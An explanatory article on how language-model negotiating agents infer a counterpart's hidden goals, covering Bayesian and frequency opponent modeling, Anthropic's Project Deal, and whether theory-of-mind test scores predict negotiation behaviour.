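# How language-model agents misread a counterpart's goals in negotiation, and whether state tracking helps

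## What does it mean for an agent to model its counterpart's goals?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with a goal and a way to act on it, such as sending messages, making offers or placing orders. In a negotiation, the agent acts for a person or company and faces a counterpart, human or machine, that acts for someone else. Each side knows roughly what it wants but has to infer what the other wants from the offers and messages it receives. From these it forms a counterpart model, which is a representation of what the other side wants, believes and will accept.

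An agent that spends money doesn't always need a model of its counterpart's goals. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes agents on Amazon's marketplace that find software, review contract terms and buy within a budget, while each company decides which purchases still go to a person. An agent that pays the listed price can ignore what the vendor would have settled for, but an agent that haggles can't. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026).

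Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when Claude agents bargained over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices, and the answers became private instructions for that person's agent. After that, no human stepped in, even to approve a deal. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Employees carried out the trades from only one version, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000.

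In a version where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a buyer's agent advertised for a bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent bid $55, and they agreed on $65. The buyer's agent had nearly revealed the most its owner would pay, yet the seller's agent still came down by about $10. The seller's agent may have thought that nobody would pay $100 for this particular bike, but we can't tell from the messages alone what it believed the buyer's limit was.

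### Why the goals stay hidden

Most negotiators are more discreet than that buyer, because a seller who knows that the buyer would go to $100 has little reason to accept $65. Experimenters build the same secrecy into their games. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), an early test of language models, had six parties negotiate over five issues in a building project. Each party had secret scores and a minimum it would accept, and the rules prohibited agents from disclosing their scores. A cooperative agent was supposed to choose the proposal with the best weighted total of its own score and everybody else's. It could not see the other scores, so it had to estimate them, and errors in its estimates directly affected its offer.

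Asking does not fully solve the problem, because the answer may be false. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran negotiations under two sets of instructions. One told agents to describe their priorities truthfully, and the other explicitly allowed agents to misrepresent them.

An agent can also misunderstand the person it works for. The interviews in Project Deal took less than ten minutes, and one employee's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. This problem is easy to confuse with misunderstanding the counterpart, but it doesn't concern the agent's model of the counterpart.

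### A buyer and a seller

Suppose a buyer and a seller have three issues to settle. The numbers below are their utility weights, the points each side earns when an issue goes entirely its way.

| Issue | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 for a low price | 50 for a high price |
| Delivery | 50 for fast delivery | 30 for slow delivery |
| Contract | 20 for three years | 20 for three years |

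Intermediate outcomes earn a proportional share, so a mid-range price gives the buyer 15 points and the seller 25. Each agent sees only its own column.

Many of the experiments use tables of this kind. Li and colleagues, for instance, gave each side 100 points to spread over five issues. Because the researchers wrote both tables, they know what each side wants and can calculate the value of every possible deal. This precision makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *PieArena*, a set of negotiation tests built on business-school cases, that people often struggle to state their preferences as points, and that a sum of points may not capture some trades at all, such as money against safety.

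An issue can be opposed, tradable or compatible. On an opposed issue, the two sides want opposite outcomes and care equally, so one side's gain is the other's loss. On tradable issues, they also want opposite outcomes but weight the issues differently, so each can give way where it cares less. On a compatible issue, both sides want the same outcome and only have to notice that they do. In the example, price and delivery are tradable and contract length is compatible. The example has no opposed issue, but a payment date worth 10 points to each side, in opposite directions, would be one.

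A side's reservation value is the worst result it would accept before walking away, and it depends on what that side could get elsewhere. Suppose both sides here have a reservation value of 30 points. The zone of possible agreement is then the set of deals that give each side more than 30. Zhu and colleagues define the zone generally as every deal ω for which *u*ᵢ(ω) > *b*ᵢ for all parties, where *u*ᵢ(ω) is what the deal is worth to party *i* and *b*ᵢ is what that party gets by walking away. A low price with fast delivery and a three-year contract would give the buyer a perfect 100 points but the seller only 20, so it falls outside the zone.

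Some deals inside the zone are better than others. Suppose the two sides agree on a high price, fast delivery and a three-year contract. The buyer gives up 30 points on price but keeps 50 on delivery, while the seller gives up 30 on delivery but keeps 50 on price. The contract length brings each side to 70 points, and no other deal has a higher total than their combined 140. The deal is also on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that cannot be improved for one side without making them worse for the other. Being on the frontier doesn't guarantee agreement, because the buyer's perfect deal is also on it and the seller would reject that deal.

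Suppose the buyer assumes that the seller has the same priorities but wants the opposite outcome on every issue. This imagined seller earns 30 points for a high price, 50 for slow delivery and 20 for a short contract. In any deal, the buyer's points and the imagined seller's add up to 100, so the buyer sees nothing to trade. Meeting halfway on every issue, which gives each side 50 points, looks fair. The real seller may well accept, since 50 is comfortably above 30, but the two would then earn 40 fewer points in total than they could have.

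That deal resulted from two separate mistakes. One is projection, attributing one's own preferences to the counterpart. The buyer cares most about delivery, so it assumes the seller does too. The other is assuming that the sides must disagree about the contract. If the buyer corrects only the second mistake, it agrees to three years at once but still splits price and delivery evenly, for 60 points each. If it corrects only the first, it trades price for delivery but still haggles over the contract, again for 60 each. In this example, each mistake lowers the pair's combined score by 20 points.

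*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of human bargaining in which most negotiators arrived expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. A substantial number also failed to notice interests that were fully compatible. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so correcting one may not correct the other. In a review of the psychology of negotiation, De Dreu (2014) wrote that negotiators face more information than they can easily manage and tend to fill the gaps from their own point of view. Li and colleagues have since measured a similar tendency in language models.

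An agent's model of its counterpart is misaligned when it differs from what the counterpart really wants or plans. Disagreement between the two sides is not an error in this sense. A buyer and a seller want different prices, and a buyer who knows that has an accurate model of the seller.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent wants, believes or intends, and to use that inference. Researchers distinguish levels of it, which a board game can illustrate. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, wrote simple negotiating programs, which did not use language models, for a game called Colored Trails. Two players each have four colored chips and start in the middle of a five-by-five board of colored tiles. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of the same color. Each player has a goal tile that the other does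 not know, and they bargain over chips before moving. A player earns 100 points for every step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it and 50 for each chip left over. A chip worth 50 points to one player may therefore be worth several hundred to the other.

A program with zero-order theory of mind learns only which offers succeed. It learns that generous offers are accepted more often, but it never represents the other player as having goals.

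A first-order program evaluates its partner's offers from the partner's position. This lets it learn something about the partner's goal from an offer, even if the partner didn't mean to reveal it. Suppose the partner offers a gray chip for a black one. For every tile that could be the partner's goal, the program calculates how the swap would change the partner's score. It rules out tiles for which the partner would lose points. It treats tiles for which the partner would gain only a little as less likely, since a player heading there would probably have asked for something else.

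A second-order program applies the same reasoning to its own offers. In an example from de Weerd and colleagues, one offer would rule out five tiles as the program's goal, while another would rule out only two. The program has reason to make the more revealing offer if it expects to do better once the partner knows what it needs. If it expects to do better by hiding its goal, it can make the less revealing offer, or even one that suggests the wrong goal. In the simulations, first-order reasoning brought limited benefits, but second-order reasoning helped a great deal, largely because it let programs use offers to communicate their interests.

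For the buyer in the example, "the seller cares most about price" is a first-order belief. "The seller thinks that I care most about price" is a second-order belief, and it can be correct even if the seller is wrong. A buyer with that second-order belief would understand why the seller keeps offering small discounts and never mentions the delivery date, and could say that delivery matters more. So when Li and colleagues asked an agent what its partner believed about it, they checked the answer against both what the partner had reported and the truth.

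Knowing what somebody wants is also different from knowing what they will do next. A seller may want a high price above all and still open by talking about delivery. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) scores the two abilities separately. With prompting alone, a small four-billion-parameter model could often identify the counterpart's preferences but was much worse at predicting the counterpart's next action.

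Words like "believes" are shorthand here. Researchers usually find out what an agent thinks its counterpart wants by asking the agent or by reading the reasoning it writes before each message. Li and colleagues warn that these reports may differ from whatever produced the agent's offers, which is a good reason to examine the deals as well.

### Four ways to lose the same points

The deals alone don't show whether an agent modeled its counterpart correctly either. If the buyer and seller get 50 points each, the buyer may have misjudged the seller, or it may have judged the seller correctly but made a poor offer. It helps to separate four faults, only the first two of which are errors in the agent's model of its counterpart.

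An agent can begin with a wrong model, like the buyer who assumes the seller is its mirror image. This may do little harm by itself. Before the first offer, an agent has almost no evidence and has to start with some assumption.

An agent can also fail to update its estimate of the counterpart's goals. Suppose the seller readily concedes fast delivery but fights over every dollar of the price. A buyer who still believes that delivery is the seller's top priority has ignored this evidence. The standard rule for revising the estimate is Bayesian updating, which shifts probability towards the goals that best explain each new offer. Evidence from human negotiators suggests that failing to update matters more than starting with a wrong estimate. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that people's biases before the talks were unrelated to how well they did,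 but that the biases they showed in the first five minutes predicted the outcome. Many people started out wrong, and the successful ones found out quickly. These findings may not apply to language models.

The third fault is failing to use a correct model, as when the buyer knows the seller's whole table and still proposes to meet halfway on everything. Venkit, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Meet*, describe something close to this in tests at the software company Salesforce, where agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale. Agents that had been told the other side's top priorities could identify what it cared about with over 70% accuracy, but they did not use this knowledge to trade. Seller agents gave buyers the models, colors and interiors they preferred, and final prices moved by less than $1,000. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also distinguishes modeling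 a counterpart from using the model, and reports that agents often had the relevant facts about their partner well before the bargaining ended.

This fault also complicates the usual remedy, in which the agent keeps a written record of its counterpart and updates it every turn. Such a record could plausibly help an agent that forgets what it has heard or never revises its first guess, but it is less clear how it would help one that correctly identifies its counterpart's goals and still makes the wrong offer.

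Finally, an agent can fail to keep an agreement. The buyer and seller settle on a high price, fast delivery and three years, but the seller's agent then books slow delivery. The buyer is left with 20 points, less than it would have accepted in the negotiation, even though both agents understood each other's goals. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied this kind of breakdown in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Pairs of agents discussed how to share a pool of resources, then placed their orders separately. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither agent earned points for that round. In some of the failures, agents lost track of commitments from one turn to the next. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, because the study used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on the first attempt,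 with access to all the information.

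## How can private goals be inferred from offers and messages?

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example knows that the seller wants a high price, slow delivery and a three-year contract, but not whether price or delivery matters more to it. The seller could then be one of two types. A price-first seller has the weights in the table, 50 points for price and 30 for delivery, and a delivery-first seller has those two weights swapped. The buyer's belief state is the probability it gives to each type. Before the first offer, the buyer has no reason to favor either type, so it gives each a probability of 0.5.

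Bayes' rule describes how an ideal reasoner would change these probabilities when an offer arrives:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ Σⱼ P(*e* | *h*ⱼ) × P(*h*ⱼ)

Here *h* is a hypothesis about the seller, such as "price comes first", and *e* is the new evidence. P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. P(*e* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability that a seller who fits the hypothesis would have behaved this way. Dividing by the sum of P(*e* | *h*)P(*h*) over all the hypotheses makes the new probabilities total 1.

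Suppose a seller concedes on delivery but not on price. A seller who cares most about price might do this with probability 0.8, and one who cares most about delivery with probability 0.2. The buyer's belief that price matters most to the seller then rises from 0.50 to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.10), or 0.80. This becomes the prior for the next offer, and a second move of the same kind raises it to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. The ideal assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which recommends flights to a user with hidden preferences, also uses its belief after each round as the prior for the next.

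Now suppose the seller may be bluffing. A delivery-first seller might fight over the price so that it can demand more in return when it finally gives way. The two types then behave more alike, and the likelihoods might be 0.6 and 0.4. The same two moves now raise the belief only to 0.60 and then 0.69, and the buyer would need seven of them to reach 0.94. If both types were equally likely to act this way, the buyer would learn nothing from these moves, however many it saw. The hard part is setting the likelihoods, because they depend on how the seller bargains, which the buyer doesn't know either.

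The belief state affects which offers look promising. A deal with a high price, fast delivery and a three-year contract is worth 70 points to a price-first seller and 50 to a delivery-first one. A deal with the same contract that splits price and delivery evenly is worth 60 to either type. If the two types are equally likely, both deals have an expected value of 60 to the seller. The first deal's expected value rises to 66 when the probability that the seller is price-first is 0.80, and to almost 69 when it is 0.94. The buyer would propose the first deal anyway, because it earns 70 from it with either type, but it can use the belief to estimate how much resistance to expect.

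Some agents assume a single hypothesis about their counterpart instead of keeping a belief state. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013) tested one such agent against 240 people in a game about disputed territory. The agent assumed that its human opponents knew the odds and costs of battle, which the game hid from them. In one version, it expected people to attack at a point where only 43% of their decisions were attacks. In another, only 21% of their offers matched its expectations. Many of these errors didn't hurt the agent's results, and some improved them. A crude model can therefore be good enough, at least when a better one would lead the agent to make the same move.

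### Learning from a sequence of offers

Researchers were writing programs to estimate a counterpart's preferences, a task called opponent modeling, long before language models could negotiate. These programs usually see only offers, and few of them. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) puts the typical number of moves before an agreement at about 5 to 30.

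With so little evidence, a program has to restrict what it will consider. Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed that a deal's value is a weighted sum over the issues, as in the buyer's and seller's table. They considered only rankings of the issues and calculated the weights from each ranking. With three issues, the weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which happen to be close to the seller's real 50, 30 and 20. Within each issue, they allowed the opponent to prefer more, prefer less or have a favorite value in between.

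The number of combinations still grows very fast. With only three possible preference shapes per issue, ten issues would produce more than 200 billion hypotheses. For larger negotiations, Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore had the program learn about each issue separately, using its current best estimates for the others.

The program also needs likelihoods, and it gets them by assuming that the opponent concedes. The opponent supposedly opens with its favorite deal and then asks for a little less each round. In the paper's formula, its target starts at 100% of its maximum and falls by five percentage points per round. For every hypothesis, the program calculates what the latest offer would be worth to such an opponent, *u*, and compares it with the target for that round, *u*′:

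P(offer | *h*) ∝ exp(−(*u* − *u*′)² ÷ 2σ²)

The closer the match, the higher the likelihood. The number σ expresses how far the opponent may stray from the assumed schedule.

In the example, a seller of either type would open with a high price, slow delivery and three years. This offer is worth 100 points to both types, so it gives no evidence of the seller's priorities. Suppose that three rounds later the seller offers to meet halfway on delivery and changes nothing else. A price-first seller would lose 15 points and be left with 85, while a delivery-first seller would lose 25 and be left with 75. The schedule predicts 85, so the offer favors the price-first hypothesis. This one offer raises the probability that the seller is price-first from 0.5 to 0.88 if σ is 5 points, but only to 0.62 if σ is 10. Hindriks and Tykhonov note that a small σ makes learning faster but can produce wrong conclusions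 if the program knows its opponent's tactics less well than that σ implies.

The assumed schedule matters even more than σ. If the seller makes the same offer five rounds after the opening instead of three, the formula's predicted value falls to 75 points. The offer now favors the delivery-first hypothesis by the same margin, so a stubborn seller who cares most about price would look like one who cares most about delivery.

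The method works well when the opponent's behavior fits its assumptions. In a negotiation over four issues on which the two sides wanted opposite outcomes, Hindriks and Tykhonov's program reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to its opponent, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program that conceded without modeling its opponent got 0.64, and its opponent got 0.56.

A simpler approach is to count how often each option appears in the opponent's offers. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version. If an opponent's offers include a Dell laptop 20 times, a Mac 15 times and an HP 10 times, the program scores the three brands at 1, 0.75 and 0.5. To estimate how much each issue matters, it starts with equal weights and raises an issue's weight whenever the opponent keeps it unchanged from one offer to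 the next. The reasoning is that people concede first on the issues they care about least.

Counting would correctly rank price above delivery for the seller. It would also rank the contract equal to price, because the seller never moves from three years. But the buyer wants three years too, so the seller has no reason to move. Counting can't distinguish an issue that stays fixed because it is vital from one that stays fixed because both sides agree on it.

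Tunalı and colleagues list other ways counting goes wrong. Many negotiating programs repeat one offer for long stretches to avoid giving away information, and the estimated weights then drift towards equality. Others vary their demands at random while conceding overall. Late in the talks, an opponent may give way on an important issue and make up for it on several minor ones, which reverses the pattern that counting relies on. To correct for these problems, they compare whole blocks of offers instead of neighboring pairs and give less weight to what happens late. Despite these problems, they report that simple counting tends to beat Bayesian models in practice, partly because it assumes less about the opponent.

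An agent can learn little from an opponent who opens with its favorite deal and repeats it until time runs out. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016), a survey of the field, calls this strategy the Hardliner. The survey also notes that opponents may change their behavior in response to the agent's offers, which makes them harder to learn about. Reservation values are even harder to estimate. The estimation methods the survey covers apply to negotiations over a single issue, usually price, and rely on the opponent conceding more slowly as it nears its limit.

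### Adding what the counterpart says

A seller who writes that the delivery date is flexible gives the buyer information that may not show up in the offers for several rounds. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) extends Hindriks and Tykhonov's method to use such remarks. A language model extracts what each message is about and whether the speaker is for or against it. A formula then converts this into a likelihood, assuming that the probability that a party says an issue is important equals that issue's share of the party's total weight.

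For the seller, that means a price-first type would stress price with probability 0.5 and a delivery-first type with probability 0.3. Hearing "price is what matters to us" therefore moves an even belief to about 0.63. To combine a message with an offer, the program multiplies their likelihoods:

P(*h* | offer, message) ∝ P(offer | *h*) × P(message | *h*) × P(*h*)

If the seller also concedes on delivery and holds on price, with the original likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the belief reaches 0.87.

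Multiplying in this way assumes that the offer and the message are independent once the seller's goals are known. A competent bluffer violates this assumption by making its messages match its offers, so the formula counts one deception as two pieces of evidence. Konishi and colleagues assumed that messages were broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could trust a speaker less when its messages and offers diverge, but this would not catch a bluffer that keeps them consistent.

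They tested the method with GPT-4.1 in the six-party building game that Abdelnabi and colleagues designed, in which only 3 of 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. Using messages as well as offers reduced the average squared error in the lead negotiator's estimates of the other parties' scores from 189 to 159, although estimates of the mayor's scores got worse. When all six agents estimated one another's preferences from both offers and messages, they agreed unanimously in 62% of 500 runs, compared with 56% using offers alone and 37% without explicit estimates. When only the lead negotiator made estimates, adding messages made almost no difference to the agreement rate (46% against 45%).

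Konishi and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to estimate the other parties' scores directly, without Bayes' rule. The lead negotiator's average error was 163, nearly as low as with the full method. Yet when all the agents estimated scores this way, they agreed unanimously in only 32% of runs, less often than when they made no estimates. Konishi and colleagues think their method helped because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties, but the difference was small. Errors ranged from 99 to 217 with their method and from 96 to 238 with the direct estimates.

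### What a language model does instead

At every turn, an ordinary language-model agent generates its next message from its instructions and the transcript so far. It has no table of hypotheses and their probabilities. Software may store some of the intermediate calculations to save time, but these come from the same text. An estimate of the seller's priorities carries over to the next turn as an explicit belief only if the agent writes it in its notes or a separate program supplies it.

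In principle, rereading all the offers together works as well as updating after each one, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way if the likelihoods are the same. In practice, a model may not give each offer its proper weight when it rereads the transcript. Rereading also doesn't guarantee that the model's view after the sixth offer is a sensible revision of its view after the fifth.

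*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) reports that language models don't reliably update their beliefs as answers come in or choose the most informative question. It proposes training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the behavior of a Bayesian program. The training examples contain either the program's actions alone or its actions plus a written scratchpad of its current beliefs. The scratchpad gives the model a chance to learn how the program reached each decision.

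Language models can nevertheless estimate preferences fairly well when asked. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) compared eight language models with two counting programs, the classical frequency model and Tunalı and colleagues' version, which compares blocks of offers.

The offers came from 60 simulated negotiations of up to 20 rounds each, between programs that conceded in roughly human ways. The five domains were a car, a holiday, energy, fruit and survival on an island, each with between 240 and 625 possible deals. After every offer, the language models and the counting programs used one side's offers so far to estimate how much each issue and each option mattered to that side. Doing this for both sides gave 120 inference tasks.

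Kuru and colleagues then ranked all the possible deals twice, once by the estimated preferences and once by the real ones, and measured how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. These were the average scores at the end of the negotiations:

| Domain | Classical counting | Counting in blocks | Best language model | Worst language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
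| Car | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.80 (o4-mini) | 0.71 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1) |
| Fruit | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.70 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.56 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Holiday | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.70 (o4-mini) |
| Island | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.58 (Llama 4 Maverick) |

In Kuru and colleagues' comparison across five domains, classical counting scored 0.78 on average, and the best language model, o4-mini, scored 0.76. Counting beat seven of the eight language models in the energy domain, six in the holiday domain and all eight in the island domain. Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform the traditional methods in most domains, but this is a generous reading of their results, because the best language model differed between domains and nobody choosing one beforehand would have known which to pick.

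The island domain accounts for much of this. It had eight issues with two options each, and the two sides' interests conflicted more than in the other domains. Kuru and colleagues suggest that a few high-priority issues dominated and that opponents behaved more predictably, which suits a program that counts repetitions.

The language models did better when judging how much deals were worth rather than ranking them. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error in the car domain was 0.13, compared with 0.24 for classical counting and 0.21 for counting in blocks. An agent may need this precision to decide whether a small concession will satisfy its counterpart. The energy domain was again an exception, with an error of 0.13 for counting in blocks and at least 0.21 for every language model.

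The setup also helped the language models considerably. The prompt included three assumptions: early offers reflect what the opponent really wants, later ones show concessions, and an issue that changes often probably matters less. The counting programs rely on the same assumptions, and the simulated opponents were largely built to fit them. The models read no messages, faced no deliberate bluffs and never had to make an offer. The results show that a language model can apply the classical rules to a short list of offers when given the rules and asked for an answer, but not that it would do so unprompted during a negotiation.

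### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study what a model represents by examining its internal calculations. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this with short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. For example, if the question is what Bob believes Carla's container holds, the right answer is "unknown".

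A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's internal values, and later tokens can draw information from earlier ones. Prakash and colleagues found that the models used this ability in a way they call a lookback, which resembles a cloakroom ticket system where one half of the ticket stays on the coat and the owner carries the other.

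Around layers 20 to 34, Llama-3-70B-Instruct marks the order in which characters and containers appear in the story. Carla and her container are both marked as second. By layers 33 to 38, the model has attached copies of these marks to the word "coffee", next to a mark for "second drink". When asked about Carla and her container, it also copies their marks to the final token. The matching marks let it find the right place in the story, but at first it retrieves only the mark for "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56, it uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

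The evidence comes from copying internal values between stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that the right answer was now the first drink, tea. They copied the final token's values from this story into the model as it processed the original one. When they copied values from after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied values from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". Beer was the wrong answer to the original question and didn't appear in the second story, but it was the first drink in the original story. The values from these layers must therefore have stood for a position rather than a particular drink.

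The model uses a similar process for what characters can see. If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model marks that sentence and later uses the mark to bring information about Bob into its answer about Carla. Prakash and colleagues are less certain what information the model retrieves in this case.

This is good evidence that the models had a systematic way of keeping one character's beliefs apart from another's. An agent might use something similar to recall that the seller, not the buyer, called the delivery date flexible. But the story states who put what into which container, so the model only has to find the right fact. A negotiation transcript doesn't normally include the seller's weights, so the agent has to estimate them from many offers. Each offer is weak evidence and some may be bluffs, and the agent can't determine how much to rely on one offer relative to the rest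 just by retrieving it.

The experiments also used only 80 examples, all of which the model already answered correctly, so they can't show what happens when a model loses track. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and in a second set of stories. None of these tests resembled twenty rounds of bargaining, in which the same few issues keep coming up and each new offer replaces the last.

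## Do theory-of-mind tests predict how a model will negotiate?

The stories about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee are a variation on the false-belief test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classic version. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch while she is away. A child who says that Sally will look for it on the table has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true.

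Passing theory-of-mind tests seems to be only weakly linked to reading a counterpart and bargaining accordingly, at least among models good enough to pass. A stronger link would be useful because these tests require a model to keep two points of view apart, which an agent fails to do when it projects its own priorities onto its counterpart.

### Passing the test and failing its variations

Michal Kosinski was among the first to report that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant wrote 40 new false-belief tasks to rule out memorized answers. GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, which Hu and colleagues describe as comparable to a six-year-old's performance.

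*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to stories that GPT-3.5 had solved. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability only fell to 95%. It was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself.

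The model's answers could also contradict each other. With the transparent bag, it answered that Sam believed she had found chocolate, but it favored popcorn when completing a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found and loved eating. An accidental extra space in the prompt changed the second answer to chocolate.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program can multiply 5 by 5 but not 213 by 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. But a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model mixed up two people's beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often missed the more basic point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it.

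Newer models handle most of these changes. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on new versions of Ullman's variations. Almost all the models still failed on two variations, one with transparent containers and one with the object on top of a container instead of inside it. In its reasoning, Claude classified one of these stories as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that a boy coming home would look for a flower where he had left it, although the flower was now in plain view somewhere else. Each variation had only two questions, so we can't tell how common such mistakes are.

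### From answering questions to taking action

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison with people, in which six models and 40 people received a set of 600 tasks in settings such as a hotel and a hospital. Each task specified what certain characters should end up believing, for example that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model or person tried to shape these beliefs by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, which controlled what each character saw.

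The models also got a question version of every task. They read a story in which the characters already held the specified beliefs and answered questions about who believed what. To pass, a model had to answer every question about the story correctly. The results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs were:

| Model | Passed question version | Passed action version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
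| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

These four models ranked in exactly the opposite order on the action tasks as on the questions. Their question scores are close together, so that order may be partly luck, but the scores did not predict GPT-5's large lead on the action tasks. Question scores did predict the weakest models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two older models that passed at most 10% of the question versions and almost none of the action versions.

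People did only the action version, and their results fell between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Their success also varied less across settings than that of any of the four models in the table. The tasks were simpler than a negotiation because the characters had no goals of their own and went wherever they were sent.

### Predicting a counterpart and adapting to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, give names to the two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent, and they measure it by regret, the number of points a player loses by not making the best response:

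regret = Σₜ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\*ₜ is what the best response would earn in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is what the player earns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two abilities the knowing-doing gap.

The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss -1. A player who always won would have no regret, and one who chose at random would have a regret of about 1 per round.

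Llama 2 70B Chat predicted 92% of its opponent's moves correctly. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.12 per round, but its actual regret was 0.86, only a little better than random play. Mixtral, another open model, predicted 97% correctly and had a regret of 0.54. A simple program that learned by trial and error had a regret of 0.08.

To test whether the models chose poorly because they hadn't first predicted the opponent's move, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what that move would be. Its regret was still 0.24, and it fell only to 0.15 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible. Regret fell further, to 0.10, when they removed the table of payoffs from that prompt, so some of the difficulty may have come from handling so much text at once.

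These were open models from 2023 and 2024. A later reasoning model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, had the opposite problem. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted just 64% of the moves correctly. Against an opponent that reacted to its moves, its regret rose to 0.91.

Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, found mixed results with newer models too. Their agents worked together in a simulated household, each with private information and a limited number of messages. On the harder tasks, seven models answered an average of 45% of the questions about one another's knowledge correctly, but completed 3% to 8% of the tasks in a single attempt. None completed any task three times out of three, though that is a stricter measure than an average score. The gap may partly reflect how the tasks were made, because the program that wrote them worked mainly from examples that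 current models, including two of the seven, had failed to complete. On the standard tasks, Gemini Pro completed more than o3 (39% against 13%) but answered fewer questions correctly (28% against 34%).

Riemer and colleagues argue that an agent can adapt to its counterpart without explicitly predicting its moves. This is true in their game, rock-paper-scissors, where a player can discover that paper keeps winning without ever thinking about the opponent. But a buyer may make only a few offers and sign one contract, which leaves little room for trial and error. To trade price for delivery on purpose, the buyer needs some idea of which one the seller cares about more.

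So the reply is more convincing for negotiation than for rock, paper, scissors, but it doesn't show that the tests predict how a model will negotiate. A model can have the information it needs and still do badly when asked for it. Mixtral's accuracy fell from 97% to 60% when Riemer and colleagues asked for its prediction as a question, and to 34% when it reasoned first. A model can also have the right answer and still make a bad move, as Llama 3 did.

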